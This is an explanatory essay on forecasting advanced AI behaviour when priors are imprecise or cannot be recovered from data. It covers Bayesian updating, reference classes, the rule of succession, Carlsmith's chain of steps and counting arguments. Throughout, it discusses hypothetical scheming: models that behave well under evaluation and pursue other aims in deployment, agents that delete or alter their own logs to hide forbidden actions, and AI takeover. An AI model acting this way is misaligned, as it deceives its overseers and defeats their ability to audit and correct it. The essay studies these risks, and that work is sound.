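# Forecasting Advanced AI Behaviour When Priors Are Not Unique or Cannot Be Recovered From Data

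## What a prior is and when evidence fails to settle it

A forecast of how an advanced AI system will behave is usually a probability. A developer may want to know how likely a coding agent is to delete its own activity logs in a given run. An evaluator may ask whether a new model is scheming, which means behaving well in training or testing in order to pursue other aims later. A government may ask how likely AI systems are to take control away from human institutions before 2050. Each answer depends on evidence and on a prior, which is the probability the forecaster gave the hypothesis before taking that evidence into account. The prior can itself rest on older evidence, on theory or on judgement alone.

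In much of science the choice of prior hardly matters, because people who start with very different priors come to hold similar views as evidence accumulates. This happens with some AI forecasts but not others. For the log-deleting agent, the forecast is about how often it deletes logs per run, which a developer can measure by running it ten thousand times and counting. Scheming is a disposition of a single system, and nobody observes it directly. A takeover would be a one-off outcome for the world, with no earlier cases to count. The prior matters more for scheming than for log deletion, and more still for a takeover.

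### Bayes' rule in odds form

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 25% is odds of 1 to 3 and 1% is odds of 1 to 99. To turn odds back into a probability, divide the first number by the sum of the two. Bayes' rule, in the odds form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out, is then a single multiplication:

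posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior is the probability of a hypothesis after taking the evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. If an inspection tool raises an alarm on half of all scheming systems and on one honest system in 2,000, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 divided by 0.0005, or 1,000. If 55% of scheming systems and 50% of honest ones would give an evasive answer to a question about their goals, an evasive answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.1.

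People easily confuse the probability of A given B with the probability of B given A. In the encyclopedia's example, 57% of the Americans who died in 2000 were 75 or older, but only about 8% of Americans of that age died that year. Similarly, the chance that a scheming system would trigger an alarm differs from the chance that a system that triggered one is scheming. Calculating the second from the first requires a prior probability that the system is scheming.

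Suppose a calm forecaster starts with a 1% probability that a certain system is scheming, and a worried one starts with 25%.

| | Prior | After evidence with a ratio of 1,000 | After evidence with a ratio of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm forecaster | 1% (odds 1 to 99) | about 91% (1,000 to 99) | about 1.1% (1.1 to 99) |
| Worried forecaster | 25% (odds 1 to 3) | about 99.7% (1,000 to 3) | about 27% (1.1 to 3) |

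After the alarm both think the system is very probably scheming. After the evasive answer they are almost exactly where they began.

The alarm has not removed the disagreement, though. The worried forecaster's odds are still 33 times the calm one's, because shared evidence multiplies both by the same number. The probabilities are closer together, since both are now near 100%. The remaining disagreement doesn't matter for deciding whether to investigate the system, but it does matter if someone needs the probability that the system is honest. The calm forecaster puts that at 9% and the worried one at 0.3%, a thirtyfold difference.

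Weak evidence can add up. Seventy-three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, have a combined ratio of a little over 1,000. But seventy-three evasive answers to rewordings of one question are not independent, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to seventy-three.

Good behaviour lowers the odds of misalignment. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) questions what it calls a naïve safety case, in which evaluators start at 50:50 and assume that a misaligned AI would misbehave on a fixed share of inputs, say 1%, independently each time. Under these assumptions, every passed test multiplies the odds of misalignment by 0.99, and after about a thousand passes the odds are below 1 in 20,000. With the same thousand passes, the calm forecaster would arrive at roughly 1 in 2.3 million and the worried one at 1 in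 70,000, a difference that would affect few decisions. But the calculation works only for an AI with a fixed strategy, and a strategic one might behave well in tests and misbehave in deployment.

### When shared evidence brings priors together

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture with worked code, simulates a case in which evidence brings two people's beliefs closer together. A sceptic expects a coin to land heads about 11% of the time and an optimist expects 89%, while the true rate is 65%. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by about one percentage point. They still disagree more about the coin's entire future, where the largest gap between their probabilities for any event has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23.

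Blackwell and Dubins proved a theorem in 1962 that applies to much more than coins. If two people with different priors watch the same endless stream of data, and neither rules out anything the other thinks possible, each can be certain at the outset that their forecasts of the rest of the stream will converge. The condition about ruling things out is strict. A forecaster who gives scheming a prior of exactly zero will stay at zero, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero.

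The theorem puts no limit on how long agreement will take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* reports critics' objection that the long run might be too long. This objection is especially serious for takeover forecasts, because forecasters might not agree until a takeover happens. The theorem also covers only agreement about future observations. Two people can agree on every future test result of a model and still disagree about its aims, if those aims never affect a result. Evidence can distinguish two hypotheses only if some possible observation is more probable under one than under the other, which is the condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives for their differing in empirical content.

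In the short run, forecasters also need to agree roughly on the likelihoods. They can when the relevant frequencies are known, as with a medical test with measured error rates. Forecasters seldom have such figures for evidence about AI. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a structured argument that a developer's models lack the abilities needed for scheming. The reviewers tried weighing the evidence by likelihood ratios but left point estimates out of their main text, partly because the numbers were highly subjective and partly because the pieces of evidence overlapped.

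When people interpret evidence differently, more of it can increase their disagreement. The essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* describes a hypothetical new model that finds many previously unknown software flaws. One forecaster concludes that capabilities are advancing faster than control over them and raises his estimate of catastrophe. Another expects the scare to lead to regulation in time and lowers hers. Both may be updating correctly. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) shows that people who update correctly on the same public evidence can come to disagree more on every dimension of a question at once, provided the question has more than one dimension.

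A forecaster can check whether the prior still matters by varying it and seeing how much the result changes. The interactive tool in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which concerns AI consciousness and not behaviour, does this by drawing the prior many times from a distribution and recalculating the result each time. For the systems with strong evidence, the resulting interval was too narrow to see on the chart. For an invented system with about half of the indicators switched on at random, the result was 0.294, with a visible interval.

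### Imprecise, non-unique and unrecoverable priors

The complaint that nobody knows the right prior can mean several things, and they call for different responses.

A prior may be non-unique because it is imprecise, meaning that the forecaster's beliefs fix only a range of probabilities or a set of distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Keynes's example of two urns that each hold ten balls. The first holds five white and five black balls, and the second holds white and black balls in an unknown proportion. Some philosophers would give drawing a white ball a probability of one half for the first urn and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the second.

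*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents an illustrative safety case for the claim that the probability of harm through an agent's scheming is below 1 in 40,000. Someone who accepted only that claim before looking at new evidence would have an imprecise prior, because any probability below 1 in 40,000 is consistent with it. A distribution over priors, like the one in the consciousness tool, contains more information, because averaging it gives a single probability.

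The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains a further distinction, made by the philosopher Isaac Levi, between two reasons a forecaster may answer "somewhere between 1% and 25%". He may have a definite opinion that he has not managed to work out precisely, in which case careful questioning would help. Or the range may be his whole opinion because his evidence supports nothing narrower, in which case pressing him for a single number only makes him invent one.

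A non-unique prior is one of several that reasonable principles permit, with no agreed reason to choose among them. The calm and the worried forecaster each have a precise prior, but the two priors differ. Subjective Bayesians think this can happen to fully rational people, because they permit any prior whose probabilities are consistent with one another. Those who hold the uniqueness thesis believe that a body of evidence permits exactly one state of opinion, even if nobody can yet say which. Whichever side is right, people forecasting AI still face the problem in practice, because no one has produced a generally accepted rule for choosing a prior. A person looking for a starting rate for human extinction through AI could count extinctions of animal species, past upheavals such as the industrial revolution, or accidents that caused mass deaths. *AI existential risk probabilities are too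 unreliable to inform policy*, an essay critical of such forecasts, lists all of these as approaches people have tried, and finds none of them informative about the development or control of superintelligent AI.

An unrecoverable prior is one that the obtainable data can neither reveal nor override. A doctor who wants a prior for a disease can look up how common it is. An evaluator cannot do the same for scheming, because there is no comparable record of advanced models known to have schemed and known not to have. Testing may not override the prior either. A small theorem in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that behavioural tests cannot distinguish between two hypotheses about a system's aims if the tests cover only a limited set of situations, the system can respond to signs that someone is evaluating it, and the hypotheses imply identical behaviour in every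 tested situation but different behaviour elsewhere. The likelihood ratio is then exactly 1, so the forecasters who started at 1% and 25% have no reason to change their estimates.

The theorem nearly restates its last assumption, and the paper presents it as a conditional limit, not as a universal impossibility. It is hard to determine whether a given system meets the assumptions, and the theorem does not cover evidence from inside the system.

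These problems can occur separately. The prior for the unknown urn was imprecise but recoverable, because counting the balls replaces the range from 0 to 1 with one number. The coin-watchers' priors were non-unique, but 600 flips removed most of the difference between them. A prior could also be unique but unrecoverable. If everyone accepted a rule that fixed the probability of scheming at 5%, the forecasters would agree, but their tests might still be unable to show whether the rule was any good.

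### Partial identification

In econometrics, a quantity is partially identified when even unlimited data of the available kind would confine it to a range rather than a point. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, distinguishes this problem from the ordinary uncertainty of small samples. Collecting more of the same data reduces sampling uncertainty, but only better data can narrow the range left by partial identification.

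Manski's basic case is missing data, which also arises in audits of AI agents. Suppose an auditor examines 10,000 runs of an agent and can read the logs of 9,000. In 180 of those, or 2%, the agent did something forbidden. If the 1,000 unreadable runs were all clean, the overall rate is 1.8%. If the agent misbehaved in every one of them, it is 11.8%. With ten million runs in the same proportions, the range is still 1.8% to 11.8%. The auditor can get a single figure of 2% by assuming that the missing runs resemble the readable ones, but that is a poor assumption if the agent sometimes damages its logs when it misbehaves. Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility, meaning that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger.

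A forecaster who wants a single number from inside the range needs a prior about the unreadable runs. Data from the readable runs will never correct that prior unless he has some reason to think the two kinds of run are connected.

### Asteroid impacts and AI takeover

Scientists can put a defensible probability on an asteroid causing a global catastrophe, even though nobody has seen one do so. The fact that nobody has seen an AI takeover therefore does not fully explain why evidence fails to settle its probability. For asteroids, scientists have two sources of data. Tracking a particular object's orbit bears directly on whether it will hit the Earth, and people who began with different guesses have to converge as the observations come in. For impacts in general, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes an estimate that starts from thousands of recorded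 small impacts. Researchers model the relation between the energy of an impact and its frequency, extend that relation to sizes never directly observed, and separately estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe.

The extension to large impacts is still an assumption, but a believable one, because the system is purely physical and the same mechanics govern large and small rocks. In identification terms, the data and credible assumptions together narrow the probability to nearly a single value.

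For AI takeover both sources are missing. The unknowns are technical progress and governance, and nobody has equations for these as well established as those for orbits. It is also unclear whether small AI failures are related to a takeover in the way small impacts are related to large ones. A chatbot's error and a coordinated seizure of power may have quite different causes, and a system planning to seize power would have reason to avoid minor offences beforehand. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that the record of AI so far fits safe and catastrophic models about equally well, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

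The problem therefore grows as forecasts move from rates to dispositions to outcomes. A developer who wants to know the rate of log deletion can usually narrow the range by running more tests or recovering more logs, as long as test runs resemble real ones. For a disposition such as scheming, that resemblance is itself in doubt. A takeover forecast involves the same doubt about dispositions, in many cases for systems that do not exist yet, and also depends on who deploys them and whether anyone could stop them in time. Each step needs its own prior, and disagreements multiply across steps. Two forecasters who differ in the same direction by a factor of five on each of three steps differ by a factor of 125 on the product, so it is not very surprising that published expert estimates of the probability of extinction from AI can differ by a factor of 100.

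## Stating the event and setting a prior from past cases

A prior is a probability for a particular event, and people who seem to disagree about AI are sometimes giving probabilities to different events. "The agent will tamper with its logs" is too vague to settle. A version that somebody could settle later is that a named model, working as a coding agent with write access to a company's servers and no internet connection, will delete or alter its own activity logs without instruction in at least one of its first million runs, before the end of 2027. An outside auditor would judge whether this had happened.

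The number of uses can greatly change the forecast. If the agent tampers in one run in a million, independently each time, the chance of at least one case is about 1% over 10,000 runs, 63% over a million and 99.995% over ten million. Two forecasters who answer 1% and 63% may agree about the model but have deployments of different sizes in mind. The choice of judge also matters. The auditor needs a copy of the logs that the agent cannot reach, because otherwise successful tampering would leave a clean record and the question would resolve as "no".

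Forecasters should also state what precautions they assume. A reader's comment on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that asteroid forecasts have a clear baseline, in which nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. AI has no such baseline, because developers work on making their systems controllable as part of building a useful product. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 published estimates and generally assumed "business as usual", meaning that people keep reducing the risk about as much as they did when the estimate appeared. Under that assumption, a forecast that frightens people into taking better precautions can turn out wrong without having been unreasonable.

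A forecasting question can be easy to settle and still not address what people want to know. When Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote their essay, more than 1,300 forecasters on the site Metaculus together gave a 96% chance that machines would reach parity with human intelligence before 2040. The question's detailed criteria define parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96% for that event but think the definition is too watered down to mean much for policy.

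### Why no finite record settles "permanent loss"

Much of the debate about AI concerns existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that no finite observation can decide whether this has happened. A permanent loss means that there is some date after which humanity never recovers. If AI systems run everything in 2100, people might still regain control by 2300 or, failing that, by 2500.

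If a rule returns "catastrophe" based on history up to some year, that same history could still be followed by a permanent recovery, which would make the verdict wrong. Similarly, a later collapse would make a verdict of "no catastrophe" wrong. So every rule that gives a verdict in finite time misclassifies some possible futures.

This is less damaging for some events than for others. The proof allows any history to continue in any way, but a species that has died out stays dead, so a finite test for human extinction would rarely be wrong. A test for lost control would be wrong more often, since people have recovered from conquest and dictatorship before. More detailed rules can make fewer mistakes, but according to the essay, the extra detail has to come from the forecaster's own view of the world, so two careful forecasters may define the event differently.

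"Potential" is also hard to define. Carlsmith (2021) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that if humanity keeps its potential whenever someone could choose a good future, then a totalitarian regime leaves that potential intact, because the regime could choose to reform. If potential means the expected value of the future, then just learning that the universe is smaller than astronomers thought could count as an existential catastrophe.

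A forecaster can use a dated, finite substitute. One might be that, by the end of 2070, AI systems that no human institution can overrule will have controlled most of the world's electricity and weapons for five years running. The substitute differs from the original in two ways:

P(permanent loss) = P(substitute) − P(substitute, then recovery) + P(permanent loss the substitute misses)

In an invented example, the substitute has a 4% chance of occurring. Subtracting a 1% chance that it occurs but is followed by recovery, and adding a 2% chance of a loss that comes too late or too gradually to count as the substitute, gives 5% for the original event. Only the 4% can be checked in 2070, and if the substitute does occur, there may be nobody free to record it. The other two figures rest on judgement.

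### Choosing a reference class

Once the event is clear, forecasters often start from a reference class, the set of past cases whose frequency serves as a starting probability for a new case. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried this for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people across a very wide range of intellectual work. His event was human extinction caused by AGI by 2070. Depending on which classes he used and how he interpreted them, he got priors from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. These are his figures for a fifty-year period:

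| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species lost after a newly capable species arrives | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Known threats to human survival, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Past inventions that could have looked threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Deaths linked to AI so far, extrapolated to everyone | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
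| Serious defects in products such as cars, drugs and meat | almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |

Freitas-Groff does not tie either end of his overall range to a particular class, but his tables suggest where they come from. The known threats to human survival have the lowest average, which fits the low end of 1 in 10,000. The high end of 1 in 6 matches a figure for megafauna (very large animals). About 67% of megafauna genera (groups of closely related species) died out after humans arrived. Humans belong to one of four living genera of great apes, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other three caused, so he divides that share by four to get 16.8%, or about 1 in 6.

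Someone could accept the megafauna comparison and still reject the division by four. If the comparison is with all primates, the divisor is 72 and the result is 0.9%. If only humans are a fair model for AGI, there is no divisor and the result is 67%. The estimate also needs an assumption about speed, because these extinctions took thousands of years. An AI that changed the world at the pace of a biological species would cause almost no such extinctions in fifty years. Freitas-Groff gives half the weight to that pace and half to a much faster one based on how much computation the AI performs.

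Even with the same classes and weights, the method of averaging changes the answer by a factor of more than 100. The ordinary average across his classes is 3.75%. The geometric average, which he takes over odds, is 0.03% because very small values pull it down much further.

We have two reasons to distrust the low class in particular. An AI pursuing a goal might adapt when people try to survive it, which an asteroid does not do. People also cannot find their own extinction in the historical record, however likely it once was, an effect that Beard and colleagues discuss as "anthropic shadow". The high class has the opposite weakness, because people design AI, whereas mammoths had no part in designing humans.

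Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a class that suits its view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a forecaster must rely on to reach a high or low number. In his tables, only the megafauna record yields an extinction probability in the mid-to-high double digits. Someone who claims a 60% prior from past cases alone therefore has to defend the megafauna comparison without the discount for other apes. The exercise helps readers examine a forecast, but it doesn't determine which forecast to make.

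### The rule of succession

If an event never occurred in a class of past cases, its frequency there is zero, so a prior set to that frequency is also zero, and no evidence can raise it. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession avoids this. Suppose an event has a fixed but unknown chance θ of happening each year. Laplace treated every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. This applies the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when nothing favours one over another.

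After n years without the event, low values of θ have gained weight, because they made those quiet years more probable. Each value now has a weight proportional to (1−θ)ⁿ. The chance of the event next year is the average of θ under these weights, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

∫ θ(1−θ)ⁿ dθ ÷ ∫ (1−θ)ⁿ dθ = 1/[(n+1)(n+2)] ÷ 1/(n+1) = 1/(n+2)

If the event has happened s times in n years, the same calculation gives (s+1)/(n+2), as if the forecaster had seen two extra years, one with the event and one without. Laplace believed the sun had risen for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days. He concluded that the chance it would not rise tomorrow was 1 in 1,826,215, as *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* recounts.

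To estimate the chance of an AI takeover, the forecaster must first decide when to start counting years without one. If the count starts in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field of artificial intelligence its name, there have been seventy such years, and the chance for next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. If it starts in 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the current wave of research, there have been fourteen, and the chance is 1/16, or 6.3%. Both starting dates are defensible, but the later one gives more than four times the risk because it discards 56 years without a takeover.

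The uniform prior is also a choice. Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that puts more weight near 0 and 1 and gives the same answers whether the forecaster describes the unknown chance as a probability or as odds. *Laplace's rule of succession in information geometry* (2015) explains that Laplace's uniform prior adds one to each count, while Jeffreys' adds one half. After n years with no events, Jeffreys' prior gives a probability of 0.5/(n+1) for an event in the next year, which is 0.7% counting from 1956 and 3.3% counting from 2012.

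Unlike either of these priors, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's version allows a serious possibility that the event cannot happen. It gives a probability of one half to "it never happens" and the other half to Laplace's uniform prior. After n years without the event, the probability that it is possible at all is only 1/(n+2). The chance of seeing it next year is that probability multiplied by Laplace's 1/(n+2). *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) points out that this chance falls with the square of n, so doubling the number of years without the event cuts it to about a quarter rather than a half.

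The differences are larger over a longer period. After n years without an event, Laplace's rule gives a chance of k/(n+k+1) for at least one event in the next k years.

| Prior | Next year, counting from 1956 | Next year, counting from 2012 | Next 25 years, counting from 1956 | Next 25 years, counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1.4% | 6.3% | 26% | 63% |
| Jeffreys | 0.7% | 3.3% | 14% | 40% |
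| Haldane | 0.02% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 3.9% |

All six forecasts for the next 25 years use the same evidence, which is that no takeover has happened. Laplace's and Jeffreys' priors are often called "noninformative", but here they give a takeover a far higher probability than Haldane's does. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) quotes the statistician Bradley Efron, who called Bayesian inference without prior information "the most important unresolved problem in statistical inference".

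The estimate also depends on how finely the forecaster divides the outcomes. Laplace's law for k categories, which *A Natural Law of Succession* sets out and criticises, gives an outcome that has never occurred in n observations a chance of 1/(n+k). With two categories, takeover and no takeover, that is 1/72, or about 1.4%, after seventy years. If the forecaster lists ten kinds of takeover separately, each gets 1/81 and together they get 10/81, or about 12%.

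The forecast also depends on what counts as a trial. Counting months instead of years barely changes it, since after 840 months without the event, Laplace's rule still gives about a 1.4% chance of it happening in the next twelve. Counting units of research effort changes the forecast a great deal, because effort has grown. If the world does as much AI research next year as in all previous years combined, there will be as many new trials as old ones, and Laplace's rule puts the chance of the event next year at almost one half.

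The rule also assumes that θ is constant, so it excludes the hypothesis that AI is safe only until it becomes capable enough to win. Seventy years without the event fit that hypothesis as well as they fit the hypothesis that AI will always be safe.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson tried to limit these choices in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He asked when researchers would develop AGI, not whether it would take over. He called his priors "semi-informative" because they use only a little information, such as when the research began, how much effort has gone into it and its lack of success so far. They leave out detailed evidence about how close current systems are to AGI.

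Davidson's main change to Laplace's rule was to choose the chance of success in the first trial deliberately. Laplace's rule sets this chance at one half, which would have been an odd forecast for the first year of AI research. Davidson instead looked at how often other ambitious research efforts and major technologies had succeeded, and used those records to judge which first-trial chances were reasonable. If the first-trial chance is p, the simplest version of his rule gives a chance of 1/(1/p + n) that the next trial succeeds after n failures, which matches Laplace's rule when p is one half.

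Suppose p is 1 in 300. After seventy failed years the chance for next year is 1/370, or 0.27%, and after fourteen it is 1/314, or 0.32%. The starting date changed Laplace's answer by a factor of four and a half, but it hardly matters here because seventy failures are weak evidence against something expected to take centuries. Davidson also ran versions in which the trials were units of research labour or computation, so a year with more effort counted as more trials.

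The weakest input is now p, the chance of success on the first trial. As Freitas-Groff observes, Davidson's report is itself in some sense a reference-class forecast, so disagreement about which reference class to use becomes disagreement about p. This is easier to resolve for AGI than for takeover, because researchers have pursued many ambitious technologies and sometimes succeeded, which gives some basis for estimating p. There is no comparable record of inventions that might have seized power from their inventors and which of them did.

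### Multiplying a chain of steps

If nobody has seen the whole event, forecasters can break it into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities. Carlsmith used this method to estimate the probability that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The middle column shows his 2021 estimates, and the outer columns shift each one by ten percentage points, capped at 100%.

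| Step, given the ones before it | Ten points lower | Carlsmith | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building attractive ones that would | 30% | 40% | 50% |
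| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **1.6%** | **5.1%** | **12.7%** |

Carlsmith called his overall figure of about 5% "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The outer columns show that small changes to each step are enough to produce a revision of that size. Few people can defend choosing 40% over 50% for a question like the third, yet the same ten-point increase at every step multiplies the result by two and a half. The high result is almost eight times the low one. A ten-point increase has the most effect on the least likely steps, since going from 40% to 50% raises the product by a quarter, while going from 80% to 90% raises it by an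 eighth.

The fourth step is a better forecasting question than the fifth because there would be evidence about whether the damage passed $1 trillion, even if accountants disagreed about it. No finite record can confirm that disempowerment is permanent, as the fifth step requires.

The steps are also correlated. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two worlds, a dangerous one described by the high column and a safer one described by the low column. The average of 12.7% and 1.6% is 7.1%, which is higher than the 5.1% from multiplying the middle estimates, because if the early steps happen, the dangerous world becomes more likely. Once the first four have happened, its probability has risen from 50% to 80%, so the probability of the fifth step should be about 46%, not 40%. A forecaster who estimates each step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened will tend to arrive at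 too low a figure.

Splitting an event into a long chain of steps can bias its estimated probability downward. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%, and a forecaster reluctant to assign 99% to anything can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Carlsmith includes an appendix meant to guard against problems with multi-step arguments.

A chain of conditional probabilities also covers only one path to catastrophe. Carlsmith's excludes people deliberately using AI to seize power, and anything after 2070. If his six numbers were exactly right, the total risk of existential catastrophe from AI would be 5.1% plus whatever the other paths add. His 5% and another person's estimate for all AI catastrophes are therefore estimates of different events.

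Forecasters who split a question into steps can still disagree, even when the steps resemble past events. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that research on enhanced influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, in which a laboratory infection had to coincide with a biosecurity failure, but the results differed by a factor of more than ten million. Forecasters of AI takeover have less data for each step.

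### The case against these numbers, and replies

Narayanan and Kapoor think that past cases can't produce a probability of human extinction from AI that a sceptic has reason to accept. They say a forecaster can draw on past cases, theory or personal judgement, and that past cases are useful only to the extent that the process behind them resembles the new one. Coin tosses resemble each other almost perfectly. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data chosen, which is good enough for an insurer. A country leaving the euro had no exact precedent in 2015, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested treating it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think the resemblance is much weaker for human extinction from AI. They call this a difference of degree, but one large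 enough to make the numbers useless for policy.

Theory can replace past cases if it is good enough. In one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Narayanan and Kapoor find no theory of AI that comes close to this. Some forecasters estimate how much computing power AGI needs by assuming that it must match the human brain. This requires one guess about the brain and another about AI, and it doesn't address whether people would lose control. Carlsmith's chain does address control, but its six probabilities are judgements arranged in a sensible order and don't come from a theory.

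The remaining basis for a prior is the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a subjective probability still needs past cases or theory behind it, and that calling it subjective only lets the forecaster avoid explaining it. They also doubt that track records can show whose judgement to trust on such a rare event.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that these particular numbers lack support, and they accept that this could change. Some defenders of forecasting reply that unique events can have probabilities too, but Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with that, so the reply doesn't address their objection.

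Carlsmith's report, which predates the essay, gives a better answer. He accepts that forecasting decades ahead is very hard but rejects "brute agnosticism", because people bet on the future through their actions whether or not they write down a number. A laboratory that releases a powerful model is acting as if the risk is below some level. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a rough estimate, but it is harder to compare with other people's. Beard and colleagues add that anyone dividing effort between several threats needs some measure of how likely each one is.

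Another reader of the essay asks how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate that risk. They answer in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. This principle is about who must justify a policy, and it gives no reason to think the probability is low.

The replies show that people have to act on some estimate, but not that any particular estimate is right. Freitas-Groff's exercise gives some support to each side because it rules out very little but shows which comparison produced each number. A forecaster could keep both ends of Freitas-Groff's range as separate priors and see whether later evidence brings them together. Even evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would raise the 1 in 10,000 prior to only about 9%, and the 1 in 6 prior to 99.5%.

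## Setting a prior from the goals or programs training might produce

A forecaster who learns little from past cases can look instead at how AI systems are made. Developers set up a neural network with a huge number of adjustable numbers, called weights, and run stochastic gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that improve the network's score on training tasks. Many settings of the weights would score well, and some of them might produce a schemer. A forecaster who knew how likely training is to reach each of these settings could set a prior for scheming without using past cases.

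### Two counting arguments for scheming

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, imagines a developer who rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, roughly the period over which training pushes the model to do well. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well, such as getting gold coins in this episode, getting something that nearly always comes with them, or getting the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode. For example, a model that wants as many paperclips or staples as possible over all of time will also collect the coins if it expects good scores now to bring it power later.

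Under the strict counting argument, training will therefore probably produce a schemer, because more of the possible high-scoring models are schemers. Carlsmith does not accept that step. The same reasoning would imply that nobody could build a car, since almost no arrangement of car parts is a car. The step assumes that training is equally likely to produce any high-scoring model, but schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that might affect which of them gradient descent produces.

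He gives a toy example with 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, so a random draw would almost never produce a non-schemer. But if each training step can halve the set of goals still in play, 100 steps are enough to cancel that ratio, and he understands that a very large training run may have more than a million. The steps help only if something in training favours non-schemers, because a schemer that did just as well as an honest model by every standard used in training would survive all of them.

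Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training avoids them all. He admits that this is "unprincipled and informal", but he still takes the number of goals that lead to a motive into account. For example, he gives little weight to the possibility that a model behaves well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, since so few goals would give it that motive. He also worries that scheming may seem likely to him partly because the people around him take it seriously.

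His overall estimate is about 25%, the figure the worried forecaster started from. He did not calculate it from a count. It also reflects reasons for doubt, such as the chance that training would keep changing a schemer's goals, which would make scheming a poor way to protect them. The estimate applies only to a model that has had standard training on varied, long real-world tasks, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and is somewhat better than humans. Someone who gave a future model a 40% chance of meeting those conditions, and no chance of scheming otherwise, would put its probability of scheming at 10%.

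### Why indifference gives no single answer

To turn a count of possible goals or programs into a probability, a forecaster has to decide which possibilities to treat as equally likely. The principle of indifference does not determine that choice, and the resulting probability depends on it.

| What the forecaster treats as equally likely | Probability of a schemer |
|---|---|
| Schemer and non-schemer | 50% |
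| Carlsmith's four kinds of high-scoring model | 25% |
| Ten goals, nine of which would lead a model to scheme | 90% |

The four kinds of model are those whose goal is what the developer rewards, those whose goal is something closely correlated with it, those whose goal is the reward itself, and schemers. The 25% matches Carlsmith's own estimate only by coincidence. The 90% is no more stable than the other figures, because dividing the one honest goal into nine variants means that schemers have nine of the eighteen goals, which brings the answer back to 50%.

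*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, compares this with a geometry puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on it) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if both ends of the chord are chosen at random. It is 1/2 if the chord is drawn through a random point on a radius, at a right angle to that radius, and 1/4 if the chord's midpoint is chosen at random from the whole disc. Each method treats a different quantity as uniformly distributed, and the wording of the puzzle doesn't determine which method to use. Likewise, "a random high-scoring AI" could mean a random goal, program or setting of the weights.

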